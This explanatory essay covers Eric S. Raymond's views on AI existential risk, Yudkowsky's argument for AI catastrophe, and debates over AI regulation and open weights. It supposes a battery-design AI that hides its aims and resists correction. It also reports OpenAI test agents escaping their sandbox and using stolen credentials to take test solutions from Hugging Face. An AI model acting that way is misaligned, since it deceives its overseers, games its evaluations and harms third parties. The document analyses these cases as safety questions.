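# Eric S. Raymond's views on existential risk from AI

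## Who is Eric S. Raymond, and what argument about AI is he responding to?

Eric S. Raymond, born in Boston in 1957, is an American programmer and writer who became one of the main public advocates of open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. He has also known the rationalists for years. This community, centered on the web forum LessWrong, tries to reason better and worries that advanced AI could end in disaster. The worst such disasters are called existential risks because they could kill all of humanity or permanently ruin its future. Raymond shares much of the rationalists' method but not their focus on AI. His known statements about AI risk are few, mainly one blog post and some comments on LessWrong, and they can only be understood alongside the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder.

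### Open source and the many-reviewers claim

Raymond's father programmed computers for Sperry Univac, and the family lived in Italy, Venezuela and England before settling in Pennsylvania (Poynder, 2006, *The Basement Interviews*). Raymond began his career in the early 1980s writing proprietary software, whose code the owner keeps secret. His reputation comes from an essay against that way of working. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (Raymond, 1997) tried to explain why Linux, an operating system that several thousand part-time programmers built over the Internet, had not collapsed into confusion. Raymond had believed that only a small group working in isolation could produce software of that size, as craftsmen build a cathedral. Linus Torvalds, who led Linux, released new versions constantly and took help from almost anyone, which reminded Raymond of a bazaar. Raymond then deliberately tested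 this approach on an email program called fetchmail and judged it a success.

In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond stated the essay's central claim, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," and named it Linus's Law. This means that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will soon pin down almost every problem and somebody will find the fix obvious. Users stress a program in different ways and have different skills, so each extra reviewer raises the chance that a bug that baffles its author will look easy to someone else. Reviewers need to talk to whoever coordinates the project but hardly at all to each other, so adding more of them adds little coordination work. Torvalds corrected one detail, saying that the person who finds a bug is often not the person who understands it, and that finding it is harder.

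Raymond's evidence was his own project and Linux, which he thought would have broken down under hidden bugs if the law were false. Neither is a comparison of matched open and closed teams. The law also assumes that people can survive and repair the mistakes. Frequent releases let some bad code out, and Raymond accepted this because an occasional botch does little harm when a corrected version soon follows.

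The essay spread quickly. In 1998 the browser company Netscape opened its source code, and employees who had pressed for the decision cited Raymond as outside support for ideas they already held. The same year he co-founded the Open Source Initiative to promote open source to business and the press, and he was its president until February 2005. He made a practical case for open source, since he thought moral appeals for free software persuaded nobody. In a 2008 essay he defended a programmer's right to sell closed programs while explaining how much he hated them. He has kept returning to the theme, and in October 2026 *Quote of the day by software pioneer Eric S. Raymond* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reported his view that "the end of software secrecy is almost upon us". Raymond has also applied his distrust of closed development to AI companies, in remarks that LessWrong gathers under *All of Eric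 Raymond's Comments + Replies*.

Raymond belongs to the Libertarian Party and campaigns for gun rights. His blog, Armed and Dangerous, covers "sex, software, politics, and firearms", according to his biography at Cato Unbound, a libertarian online journal. In 2012 he praised Defense Distributed there, a group that publishes designs for printable guns, because he welcomed anything that made it harder for governments and criminals to monopolize force. This suggests he would want strong reasons before letting a few institutions control any powerful technology, though that is an inference from his politics and he did not write it there about AI.

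### A rationalist before the rationalists

Raymond has described himself as "a fellow-traveler and ally" of the LessWrong culture, but not really part of it. This is partly because of his age. In the 1970s, he learned much of what LessWrong teaches from General Semantics, a discipline of clear thinking that Alfred Korzybski set out in *Science and Sanity* (1933). Its best-known maxim, "the map is not the territory," means that a description leaves things out, and that people go wrong when they treat their words as the things themselves. Its students practice noticing how far a statement is from what anyone observed, and they distrust the word "is" where it equates two different things.

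People disagree about how much of this was sound. In the LessWrong discussion of Raymond's post *Me and Less Wrong*, one participant cited the science writer Martin Gardner's view that Korzybski had contributed nothing significant to the fields he wrote about. Another replied that *Science and Sanity* was a work of synthesis, so it shouldn't be faulted for lacking originality. The same participant recommended the Sequences, Yudkowsky's late-2000s essays on reasoning that became the founding texts of LessWrong, to anyone who wanted Korzybski's themes in modern form. Raymond himself credits General Semantics with making his thinking more efficient, but he calls Korzybski a terrible writer and says some of his ideas have aged badly.

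He told this history to the rationalists in March 2021, in *Rationalism before the Sequences*. He argued that Yudkowsky's project grew from materials other people had already been collecting alone, and that Yudkowsky's achievement was to turn them into a system one person could teach another. Raymond names four sources: General Semantics, analytic philosophy, science fiction about people who train themselves to think better, and Zen Buddhism, which he values for loosening attachment to beliefs. He checked the influences with Yudkowsky by email and marked the books Yudkowsky said he had read. Raymond's account fits imperfectly, because Yudkowsky had learned the philosophy secondhand and had not read the texts Raymond considers central. The two had also encountered each other on an email list before the Sequences existed, and in 2005 Yudkowsky sent Raymond a book manuscript to review.

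LessWrong readers liked the essay, which GreaterWrong's *General Semantics* page lists with 596 points and 83 comments. In the comments, Yudkowsky endorsed the essay's history but rejected one of its philosophical doctrines, that the meaning of a claim lies in the observations it predicts. He held that a galaxy too distant for anyone ever to observe still exists, and that saying so is meaningful. Raymond replied that the claim just describes what people would see if they could look.

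The essay does not discuss danger from AI. Raymond sets aside transhumanism, the hope of remaking human beings through technology, because nobody could act on it when he was young. But one commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had credited two books, by K. Eric Drexler and Ed Regis, with making him a transhumanist, and linked his early ideas about AI to that tradition. If this is right, Raymond and Yudkowsky shared the sources of their method more than the sources of Yudkowsky's fear, so they could agree about how to think without agreeing about AI.

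### Yudkowsky's argument in five steps

There is no single official case for AI catastrophe. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain about this in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to critics of their AI company, Mechanize, but note that the AI safety community does have a central figure, Yudkowsky. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, earlier called the Singularity Institute. He gave an early version of the argument with Shulman and colleagues in a short paper, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), and a later version with Soares in a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

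For example, a company might train an AI to design batteries and score each design by how much energy a cell stores per kilogram.

1. AI can exceed human ability. Evolution did not optimize people for intelligence. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggest that humans are the "possibly dumbest species capable of producing a technological civilization", since they are the first to have managed it. Nothing known makes the human level a ceiling. The battery AI passes the company's engineers, and because hard design work rewards skill in programming and planning, it comes to surpass people there too.

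2. It may improve itself quickly. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a machine able to improve machines would find further improvements once it had become smarter. Yudkowsky and colleagues add that powerful AI may arrive when there is already plenty of hardware on which to run many fast copies. The battery AI rewrites its own software, and the better version does the next round of rewriting. Takeoff is the name for this passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and a fast takeoff is one too quick for people to correct their mistakes.

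3. Capability does not bring good goals. Skill at reaching an end does not determine which end an AI pursues. What people value is complicated, and they cannot read it off by looking inward, so developers cannot simply write it down. The battery AI may understand perfectly well that its makers also want clean rivers and living customers. Its training rewarded energy per kilogram.

4. Most goals give an AI a reason to gain resources and to resist correction. More electricity, more metal and more laboratories all mean better cells, and humans need some of the same resources. An AI that its makers switch off designs nothing, and one that they retrain will pursue something else. The battery AI therefore has a reason to look harmless until nobody can stop it. It needs no hatred of people for this, only a use for what they depend on.

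5. A first failure may be final. The company can recall a bad battery. It cannot recall an AI that has outgrown its control, and tests on a weaker version may reveal little if that version had reason to behave. For Yudkowsky and Soares, a conflict with such an AI would resemble chess between a person and a modern program, which the person loses without making it close. If the loss is extinction, nobody remains to learn from it.

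The 2025 statement is more confident than the 2010 one. In 2010 Yudkowsky and his co-authors wrote that a broad range of designs "could" cause extinction, and declined to predict whether things would go well or badly. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives loss of control as the expected result of building superhuman AI. The careers organization 80,000 Hours puts the book's claim more bluntly in *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026): the present course toward superintelligent AI will kill everyone.

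### Which steps a skeptic could deny

The conclusion needs all five steps, or something close to them, but denying one has different consequences from denying another.

| Step | What a skeptic could hold instead | What remains of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Greater than human ability | AI stalls near or below the human level in the skills that bring power | Accidents and misuse |
| 2. Rapid self-improvement | Each gain is harder than the last, so takeoff stretches over many years | The same hazards, with more time to correct them |
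| 3. Goals independent of capability | Training passes on enough of what people value | Cases where training goes wrong |
| 4. Resources and resistance | An AI can have limited aims and accept shutdown | Errors by a powerful but correctable tool |
| 5. No second chance | Failures come early and small enough to learn from | Serious accidents that improve later designs |

Step 1 has become hard to deny. AI Frontiers reported in September 2025 that AI systems were solving advanced mathematics problems and diagnosing illness at expert level, two years after struggling with basic reasoning. Step 2 is less certain, and Yudkowsky and colleagues gave the best reason for doubt, which is that an AI may make the easiest improvements first and then face diminishing returns. They judged that the rate would probably be high but admitted it was hard to estimate. The battery case offers support for both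 views. Building new cells and wearing them out takes months, but an AI can revise its own software without waiting for those tests.

Step 5 is much weaker without step 2. A slow takeoff would give people years to notice trouble, unless step 4 is also true and the AI spends those years concealing what it wants. Linus's Law has the same problem. Having many reviewers works well when a bug has visible effects that users can report, but an AI that behaves well under inspection gives them nothing to report, and a fatal error can't be fixed in a later release. One could answer that more people examining an AI's inner workings would be more likely to catch the concealment, but that works only if there are signs to find before the failure.

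Accepting the danger also leaves open what to do about it. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues doubted that a global treaty restricting AI could hold, because the benefits and competitive advantages of AI would tempt countries to break it. They proposed Friendly AI instead, a very capable AI whose goals stay good for people as it improves itself. They wanted a machine that prefers to be Friendly, rather than a hostile one restrained by an added conscience. They expected that preference to last for the same reason that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. Nobody could guarantee the results, but the AI's makers might be able to verify its goals. Similarly, inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue could show that it searched for winning positions, without proving that it would beat Kasparov. The AI would have to learn human values by observing people and asking them questions.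 It would also have to leave room for those values to develop, since a machine fixed on the morals of 1800 might now be fighting to restore slavery.

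## What has Raymond said about Friendly AI and rapid takeoff?

Raymond has said that the Friendly AI problem does not particularly concern him and that he is glad other people are working on it. He wrote this in *Me and Less Wrong*, a blog post responding to people who had asked about his stance toward the rationalists. The post probably dates from 2013 or 2014, since a commenter in the LessWrong discussion said that Korzybski, whose main book came out in 1933, wrote 80 years ago. No statement by Raymond about takeoff, fast or slow, has been found, but he has written so much on his blog and on X that one may well exist.

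### The remark about Friendly AI

Raymond wrote, "I am not myself particularly concerned with the Friendly AI problem." He called it "good and necessary" that others were working on it, and he was glad that at least one of them was as bright as Yudkowsky, which made it "one less thing for me to worry about". He recalled that the only time the two had met in person, they were completing each other's sentences within fifteen minutes.

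Raymond called research on Friendly AI "necessary", which it is only if AI might otherwise turn out badly. He therefore seems to have accepted that a very capable AI would not automatically have good goals. Someone who expected intelligent machines to be kind by default, or who thought nobody could ever build them, might call the research interesting but would be unlikely to call it necessary. In this remark, Raymond does not deny any of the five steps in Yudkowsky's argument.

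However, Raymond gave no probability or date in the post, and he did not say whether he thought a failure would kill everyone or just do a lot of damage. He was writing a friendly post about people he liked, which gave him a reason to be gracious about their main project. He also may not have known the arguments in detail. In 2021 he told LessWrong readers that he had not followed the forum all that closely, and that his connection was more through knowing some of the key people, notably Yudkowsky and the blogger Scott Alexander.

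### Does declining to work on a problem mean doubting it?

One commenter in the LessWrong thread thought Raymond's remark made little sense. The commenter wrote that Yudkowsky was smart but obviously could not solve Friendly AI by himself, and that far fewer resources were going into the problem than anyone who accepted the threat should want. Another commenter correctly replied that Raymond had never claimed Yudkowsky could do it alone, since Raymond wrote "at least one of them". In an edit, the first commenter conceded that Raymond could have reasons for leaving the problem to others besides thinking enough people were already working on it.

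Commenters in the thread then discussed what someone who accepts the threat should do about it. One held that people can justifiably work on other things unless unfriendly AI is so large a problem that nothing else matters. Someone objected that at any given time there is probably just one best use of a person's next hour or dollar, and that choosing anything else might be justifiable but would not do the most good. The reply was that people have different comparative advantages, and that effort, unlike money, does not transfer from one person to another.

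Suppose a gifted mathematician does ten units of good in an hour of work on Friendly AI, while a programmer does one unit in an hour on Friendly AI and five in an hour on ordinary software. The programmer should then write software, even if Friendly AI is the more important problem. But the programmer's money buys the mathematician's time as well as anyone else's money does. A person can therefore use comparative advantage to justify not doing the research, but not to justify refusing to help pay for it. Raymond may not have had much money to give. In a later comment, he agreed that he had become famous by carrying ideas from one field into another, and added that the "riches" part had eluded him.

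That comment also suggests that his own advantage was in explaining a technical community to outsiders. He credited his reputation to applying cultural anthropology, evolutionary psychology and libertarian economics to software engineering, and he had used the results to explain open source to companies and the press. In 2021 a LessWrong reader told him that the rationalists could use "some of the same treatment", because they were timid and poorly funded while their opponents were loud and charismatic. If so, comparative advantage is partly an argument against Raymond's choice, since he was unusually good at explaining such communities. Still, advocacy needs conviction, and someone who was not particularly concerned would have been a poor spokesman. Another commenter in the earlier thread thought, more simply, that smart people do better on important problems that fascinate them than on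 more important ones that don't.

People can decline to work on a problem without doubting that it is real. Many accept that antibiotic resistance could kill millions, yet do nothing about it. Raymond's calm is more informative than his inaction. If he had thought AI would probably kill everyone within his lifetime, one bright researcher would have been little comfort. He probably thought the danger was unlikely, far off, or likely to be solved by the work already under way. It is unclear from the remark which he believed. Thinking the danger was far off would not make him an opponent of Yudkowsky's argument, because none of its steps depends on when AI passes human ability. The remark is also about a decade older than GPT-4, which LessWrong users were discussing with Raymond by 2023, so it is a poor guide to how worried he is now.

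### The conference invitation and the wheat shortage

Raymond came closer to the subject when a LessWrong user called GradientDissenter invited him to a conference. The comments around his reply suggest that this was probably in 2022 or 2023. Raymond said he was "pleased and honored" and would normally have jumped at the chance, but he was recovering from major surgery and didn't have the stamina. He thought he could "add some value to the conversation about X-risks" and said he might have answered differently if the event had been a month later. He added that he would be very interested in attending any future one, and the organizer promised to get in touch if there was another.

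He did not say what he would have added. Existential risks also include engineered pandemics and nuclear war, so the reply does not show that he would have talked about AI, or which side he would have taken. But he considered the subject worth his time, which is some evidence that he does not find the whole concern foolish, although people also go to conferences to disagree.

An exchange about food is a better record of how Raymond reasons about a danger he takes seriously. After Russia invaded Ukraine, he argued on LessWrong that the loss of both countries' wheat could cause famine in places like Egypt and Bangladesh. He admitted he did not know how to quantify the risk. He believed in it because analysts such as the geopolitics writer Peter Zeihan called it serious, and because he found it hard to think of a plausible scenario in which so much wheat disappeared every month and nobody starved.

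Raymond had written that sanctions on Russia would remove 40% of the normal feedstock for fertilizer, but another commenter found that Russia produced only about 5.8% of the world's phosphate. Raymond replied that he should have said 40% of the feedstock for exported fertilizer, a figure he had taken from one of Zeihan's talks without knowing its source. He also accepted an argument that the world could tolerate phosphate at three times the current price, but pointed out that mines cannot easily raise output because equipment and, in many countries, regulatory approvals cost so much. He blamed competition for the underlying weakness. Investors see a full warehouse as wasted money, so companies that keep reserves lose out to companies that don't. This is a notable argument from a libertarian, since it means that a market can remove protection everyone will later need.

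Raymond's test for famine was whether he could imagine a plausible way for things to go well. Many people can easily do this for AI by imagining systems that improve over decades while engineers fix each failure as it appears. Yudkowsky's argument makes it harder, because they must also explain why at least one of the five steps fails. In his remark about Friendly AI, Raymond offered no such explanation and only hoped that Yudkowsky and others would deal with the problem.

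### Against deferring to experts

Raymond's reliance on Zeihan is a little surprising, because he had earlier attacked the idea that people should defer to experts. That dispute, which was not about AI, began with a late 2017 essay by Gregory Lewis, who posted on LessWrong as Thrasymachus. A few days later, the blog post *Epistemic modesty* (2017) independently made very similar points.

Lewis argued that on almost any question people should give scarcely any weight to the view they personally find most persuasive, and should believe whatever an idealized group of experts would conclude. In his main example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have shared all their evidence. Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% confident. Oliver, who knows nothing about trees, has no reason to favor either of them, so his best estimate is the average:

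(0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6

Lewis thought Adam should also move to 60%, because nothing about being Adam makes his reading of the leaves more reliable than Beatrice's. If he stops at 70% because the leaves still look convincing to him, he counts them twice, since they already brought him to 80%. Averaging also reduces random error, as it does with several readings from a bad thermometer.

Raymond called this "utterly horrible advice" and pointed readers to a detailed response on his blog, *Against modesty, and for the Fischer set*. Lewis replied that Raymond might have liked the essay better if he had looked at its section on how immodesty benefits a community. Lewis wanted some people to go against expert opinion and act as if they were right, because that is how a field makes discoveries, but he asked them to keep their considered beliefs in line with the experts while they did it.

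This distinction covers part of what Raymond cared about. In another LessWrong comment, he said his rule for unsolved problems is to work out how other people have probably attacked them and avoid those approaches, since somebody would already have succeeded if they worked. The rule is about what to try, so a person could follow it and still agree with Lewis about what to believe.

Other LessWrong readers made objections that are harder for Lewis to accommodate. One agreed that a peer's honest and independent opinion deserves equal weight, but said that in real life, people have rarely verified that an opinion is either honest or independent. Another pointed out that dissenters look for questions on which bad incentives have misled the experts, rather than choosing questions at random, and that averaging does not help when most of the opinions are wrong in the same direction.

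Using Lewis's method to decide what to think about AI would require choosing the experts first, and people who build AI, forecast technology or study catastrophic risk may disagree. Having rejected the method, Raymond could not consistently dismiss Yudkowsky's argument just because most experts did, but he also had no duty to accept it because clever friends found it convincing. Yudkowsky's view was closer to Raymond's than to Lewis's, and he had just published a book, *Inadequate Equilibria*, that criticized habitual modesty in a broader sense.

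### Arguments with Yudkowsky about intelligence and meaning

When LessWrong was new, Raymond and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to explain intelligence. In *The Futility of Emergence*, Yudkowsky had complained about people who call intelligence an "emergent" property of the brain. Raymond thought that calling it emergent made the definite claim that no possible account could explain intelligence using only neurons and subsystems of neurons as its units. Yudkowsky replied that everyone who defended the word to him gave it a useful meaning, but a different one each time. He wanted people to drop the word and say what they meant.

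They were talking about brains, but if intelligence depends on a level of organization above the neuron, a computer with the same organization might also be intelligent. Raymond's position therefore doesn't support the idea that AI must stop short of human ability. He did not draw this conclusion himself in the comment Yudkowsky quoted.

Raymond and Yudkowsky's 2021 dispute was about meaning, not AI. Raymond held that a claim about unobservable galaxies describes what people would see if they could look, and he told Yudkowsky that they differed only in terminology. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that seeing those galaxies would break a law of physics, so the claim that they exist cannot get its meaning from experiences anyone could expect to have. He compared the galaxies to the other worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum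 event happens, but in branches that cannot observe one another. If an imaginary faster-than-light trip makes claims about the galaxies meaningful, he argued, an imaginary trip to another branch should do the same for claims about the branches.

Raymond replied that the two trips are different. Miguel Alcubierre found a solution to the equations of general relativity that seems to leave a theoretical opening for faster-than-light travel, and people know what a field of stars would look like from far away. Raymond saw no equivalent of either for travel between quantum worlds. Another commenter pointed out that whether people can say the galaxies exist would now depend on whether faster-than-light travel is possible, and that a person who knew for certain it wasn't might have to deny the existence of galaxies that a less informed person could affirm.

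Raymond had given Yudkowsky a better answer earlier in the exchange. Following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, he held that a statement is meaningful only if some condition would make it true, even if nobody can check it. For example, a teapot either orbits between Earth and Mars or it doesn't, even if no telescope can detect it. This comes close to Yudkowsky's view that any meaningful belief has a truth condition. It also means that Raymond can't dismiss a prediction that AI will kill everyone as meaningless just because no human would be left to confirm it, since the prediction still describes what a visitor to Earth would find.

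## Why does Raymond object to restricting AI in the name of safety?

Raymond fears that the danger from AI could become an excuse for dictatorship, and he does not trust AI companies to test their own products properly. He gave both reasons in one LessWrong comment, his most direct known statement about AI risk. The exchange probably took place in 2023, because a reply to him described how OpenAI had prepared GPT-4, which came out that March, and mentioned ARC Evals, a testing group that changed its name to METR in December.

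### The threat of "killer AIs"

Raymond acknowledged that a hopeful claim about AI depended heavily on the word "might". Nobody can guarantee a happy solution, he wrote, so the best people can do is steer away from futures they know they don't want. His example was "a grinding totalitarianism" whose rulers claim to be saving everyone from "the looming threat of killer AIs".

Raymond was objecting to one remedy for the danger from AI, and his argument does not depend on AI being harmless. Someone who thought AI had a real chance of killing everyone could accept the whole argument, which is also consistent with Raymond's earlier view that work on Friendly AI was necessary.

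People also know they don't want extinction. Raymond's rule therefore supports opposing controls on AI only with the added premise that they are more likely to bring tyranny than to prevent a catastrophe. He may have thought this premise too obvious to state, since history contains many police states and no AI takeovers. But the lack of past takeovers is weak evidence against the risk, because people could not look back on one that had destroyed their civilization.

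Raymond's objection depends on the missing premise, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that without controls there is a 5% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of permanent dictatorship, and that the two are equally bad. Harsh controls cut the risk of extinction to 2% but raise the risk of dictatorship to 6%, so the total risk rises from 6% to 8%. Milder controls cut the risk of extinction to 3% and raise the risk of dictatorship to 2%, so the total falls to 5%. In this example, Raymond's objection would hold only for the harsh controls.

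Raymond did not say which controls he had in mind. In 2023, Yudkowsky called for an international agreement to track and limit the specialized chips that train AI, with no exceptions, and with military force against violators if necessary. Enforcing it would require inspecting data centers everywhere for as long as the danger lasted, which is close to what Raymond feared. A law that made a few large companies test their models before release would not require such inspections.

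In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued that even moderate rules could end badly. If the law keeps powerful models from the public, he reasoned, the only people who have them will be those rich enough to train their own or unscrupulous enough to steal one. He thought such groups could become more powerful than any state, and that large differences in power have historically led to violence and subjugation. Howard's argument supplies a step that Raymond left out.

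By early 2021, Raymond had made a similar argument about moderating online communities, writing in a comment that they should "consciously reject" safety as a goal. He argued that a community that adopts it risks handing control to whoever performs offense most loudly. He thought compromise had been possible when people pursued safety honestly and regretted any loss of freedom, but that many now used it as a pretext for suppressing ideas. When someone distinguished attacks on people from disagreement with ideas, he replied that those who use safety as a pretext deliberately stretch the meaning of "attack". He admitted that rejecting safety would make politeness harder to enforce, and he accepted that.

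In both comments, Raymond worries about who decides what counts as a threat. The parallel is limited because a mistake about AI may be permanent, whereas a forum that tolerates too much rudeness can change its rules the next month.

### Will companies test their models properly?

The other person had also argued that "at least with the current system" corporations can test models before releasing them, apparently in contrast to open release, where anyone can download a model. Raymond answered that the history of proprietary software "does not inspire any confidence at all" that companies will test adequately, "or even at all". He wrote that getting to market first almost always wins over quality, and that strong opinions about AI risk will not change that.

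Someone replied that OpenAI seemed to have held GPT-4 back for several months and had brought in ARC Evals and other experts to help judge the risks of releasing it. ARC Evals examined whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. This answers "or even at all" well but "adequately" less well, because OpenAI decided how long to wait and whom to invite, and nothing obliged it to do the same for its next model. One careful release is also compatible with Raymond's "almost always".

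Both sides of the exchange assumed that the danger begins when a company releases a model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) disputes this, because a company's staff may use a powerful model long before the public does, and someone may steal it. METR recommended less emphasis on extra tests just before release and more on forecasting models' abilities, monitoring their internal use and securing them against theft. At a minimum, it wanted companies to test a model for dangerous abilities before using it widely themselves.

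In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, demonstrated this by breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing their hacking skill and had deliberately left off the safeguards it uses for released models. According to OpenAI, the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in networking software to reach the Internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their test, and got in with the help of stolen credentials. They then took the solutions from the platform's production database. The models behind the agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI described as more capable.

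The break-in supports Raymond's distrust of closed development, though for a reason he did not give. The damage came from a test OpenAI was running, not from skipping one to get to market sooner. Publishing the agents' models would not have made them safer, since anyone could then have run them without safeguards. Openness might have helped with the networking software, which was ordinary code that outside reviewers could have checked. It did help with the defense, because Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open models of its own when OpenAI got in touch.

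Some evidence also counts against Raymond's prediction that worries about AI would not change how companies behave. In the same week as its account of the break-in, OpenAI published a post on the safety of models that work on long tasks. OpenAI said it had paused a deployment, trained the model to follow its developers' intentions more closely, and added guardrails. A company racing its competitors loses ground when it delays a product. However, these safeguards were meant for deployed models, so they did not protect Hugging Face, and OpenAI decided for itself when to switch them on. Raymond's prediction looks too strong, but it is still a good reason to want inspectors whom the company does not choose.

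### Does an end to software secrecy open up AI?

Raymond's remark that "the end of software secrecy is almost upon us" suggests he expects closed development to lose anyway. In October 2026, Afifi-Sabet presented the remark as declaring victory for open source and passing judgment on proprietary software after "a string of surprising incidents". The quoted words are about software in general and do not mention AI.

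Even if Raymond is right about software, AI models could stay secret, because a model consists mainly of weights rather than code. Hyperdimensional's *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?* describes weights as billions or even trillions of numbers that training produces. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps them on its own computers. Someone with all of OpenAI's source code would know how it trains a model but would still need the weights, or enough computing power to produce new ones.

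The difference also weakens Raymond's claim that enough reviewers will find any bug. A programmer can read the faulty line in Linux's source code, see why it fails and write a better one, but nobody can read a model's weights this way. *Free is good* (Secrets of OPM, 2026) disputes the idea that AI is safest in a few closed vaults, and points out that the Internet runs on open standards and Linux runs as much as 90% of public cloud infrastructure. This is impressive evidence about code, but it is of little help in judging whether outsiders could find a hidden tendency in a model's trillion weights.

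Outsiders can still learn about a model from its weights by running it on unusual inputs, measuring what happens inside it, and retraining it to see what changes. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the open research group EleutherAI, argued in 2021 that safety researchers need this access. Two LessWrong users later skimmed summaries of about 20 papers that cited Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. They judged that seven did more for safety than for AI's abilities, five did the reverse, and eight favored neither. This was a quick look at a small sample, but it suggests that releasing Llama 2 was mildly good for safety research.

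The programmer antirez, who created the database Redis, makes a more practical argument. Language models are now good at finding security flaws, so volunteers who maintain open-source programs without access to the best models will miss bugs that attackers with better models can find. Raymond's law applies here as he meant it to, because the model is helping people review code.

Open weights may not spread power as widely as Raymond would probably like. Kelkar (2026) argues in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history* that open source was meant to free computer users but freed developers instead. Kelkar also quotes the researcher Ben Recht, who complains that small innovations on small models have no impact outside the big companies. If only a few firms can afford to train a strong model, everyone else depends on what those firms choose to give away.

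### Can anyone recall a released model?

Raymond could tolerate an occasional bad release because users would soon install the corrected version. With open weights, the people most likely to misuse a model have no reason to install the correction. *Navigating the open source AI landscape*, a 2023 survey posted on LessWrong, gives several examples. Hugging Face disabled GPT-4chan, a model trained on an offensive message board, but copies of its weights stayed online. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could easily remove its safety filters. Meta at first gave its LLaMA model only to approved applicants, but the weights leaked. Researchers at Stanford then turned the model into a chatbot with three hours of training that cost $600.

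The LLaMA leak is also a reason not to rely on secrecy. Antirez thinks leaks from the leading companies are the real risk, and that developers could make open models safer by leaving certain branches of science out of their training data. But a developer can at least shut down a closed model that nobody has stolen.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023) concluded that some future models may be so dangerous that they should not be open-sourced, "at least not initially". It explored alternatives such as structured access, in which the developer controls who can use a model and for what. A commenter on the 2023 survey objected that the Open Source Initiative, which Raymond co-founded, forbids this. The commenter was correct, because the organization's definition of open source rules out restrictions on who may use a program or why.

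The LessWrong post *Thoughts on open source AI* proposed a compromise that would end in full release. It borrows from cryptography, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the affected parties and gives them time to fix it before publishing. Google allowed 90 days when it broke SHA-1, a widely used method of checking that data has not changed. Under the proposal, evaluators would work out what new harm a model could do once anyone could retrain it and combine it with other tools. They would disclose these dangers, and the developer could release the weights once society had defenses against the dangers. There would be no deadline, so the developer would wait ten years if a defense took that long to build.

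The proposal's author endorsed it only about halfway, mainly because evaluators might miss something that millions of users would find. Commenters added that advances in retraining could make a harmless model dangerous after its release, and that requiring proof of no new harms might amount to a ban. The author had also imagined open models staying two years behind the best closed ones, which would leave time to prepare, but they are now only months behind.

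One commenter raises an objection relevant to Raymond's fear of totalitarianism, which is that the only real defense against AI-designed bioweapons might be to monitor the entire Internet. A government that wants to control a closed model can inspect the company that runs it. Once the weights are public, any of millions of people could misuse them, so the government has a reason to watch them all. This hardly matters for models that cannot do great harm, and Raymond's case against restricting those is strong. But releasing the weights of a model that could help an amateur start a pandemic might bring about the surveillance he wants to avoid.
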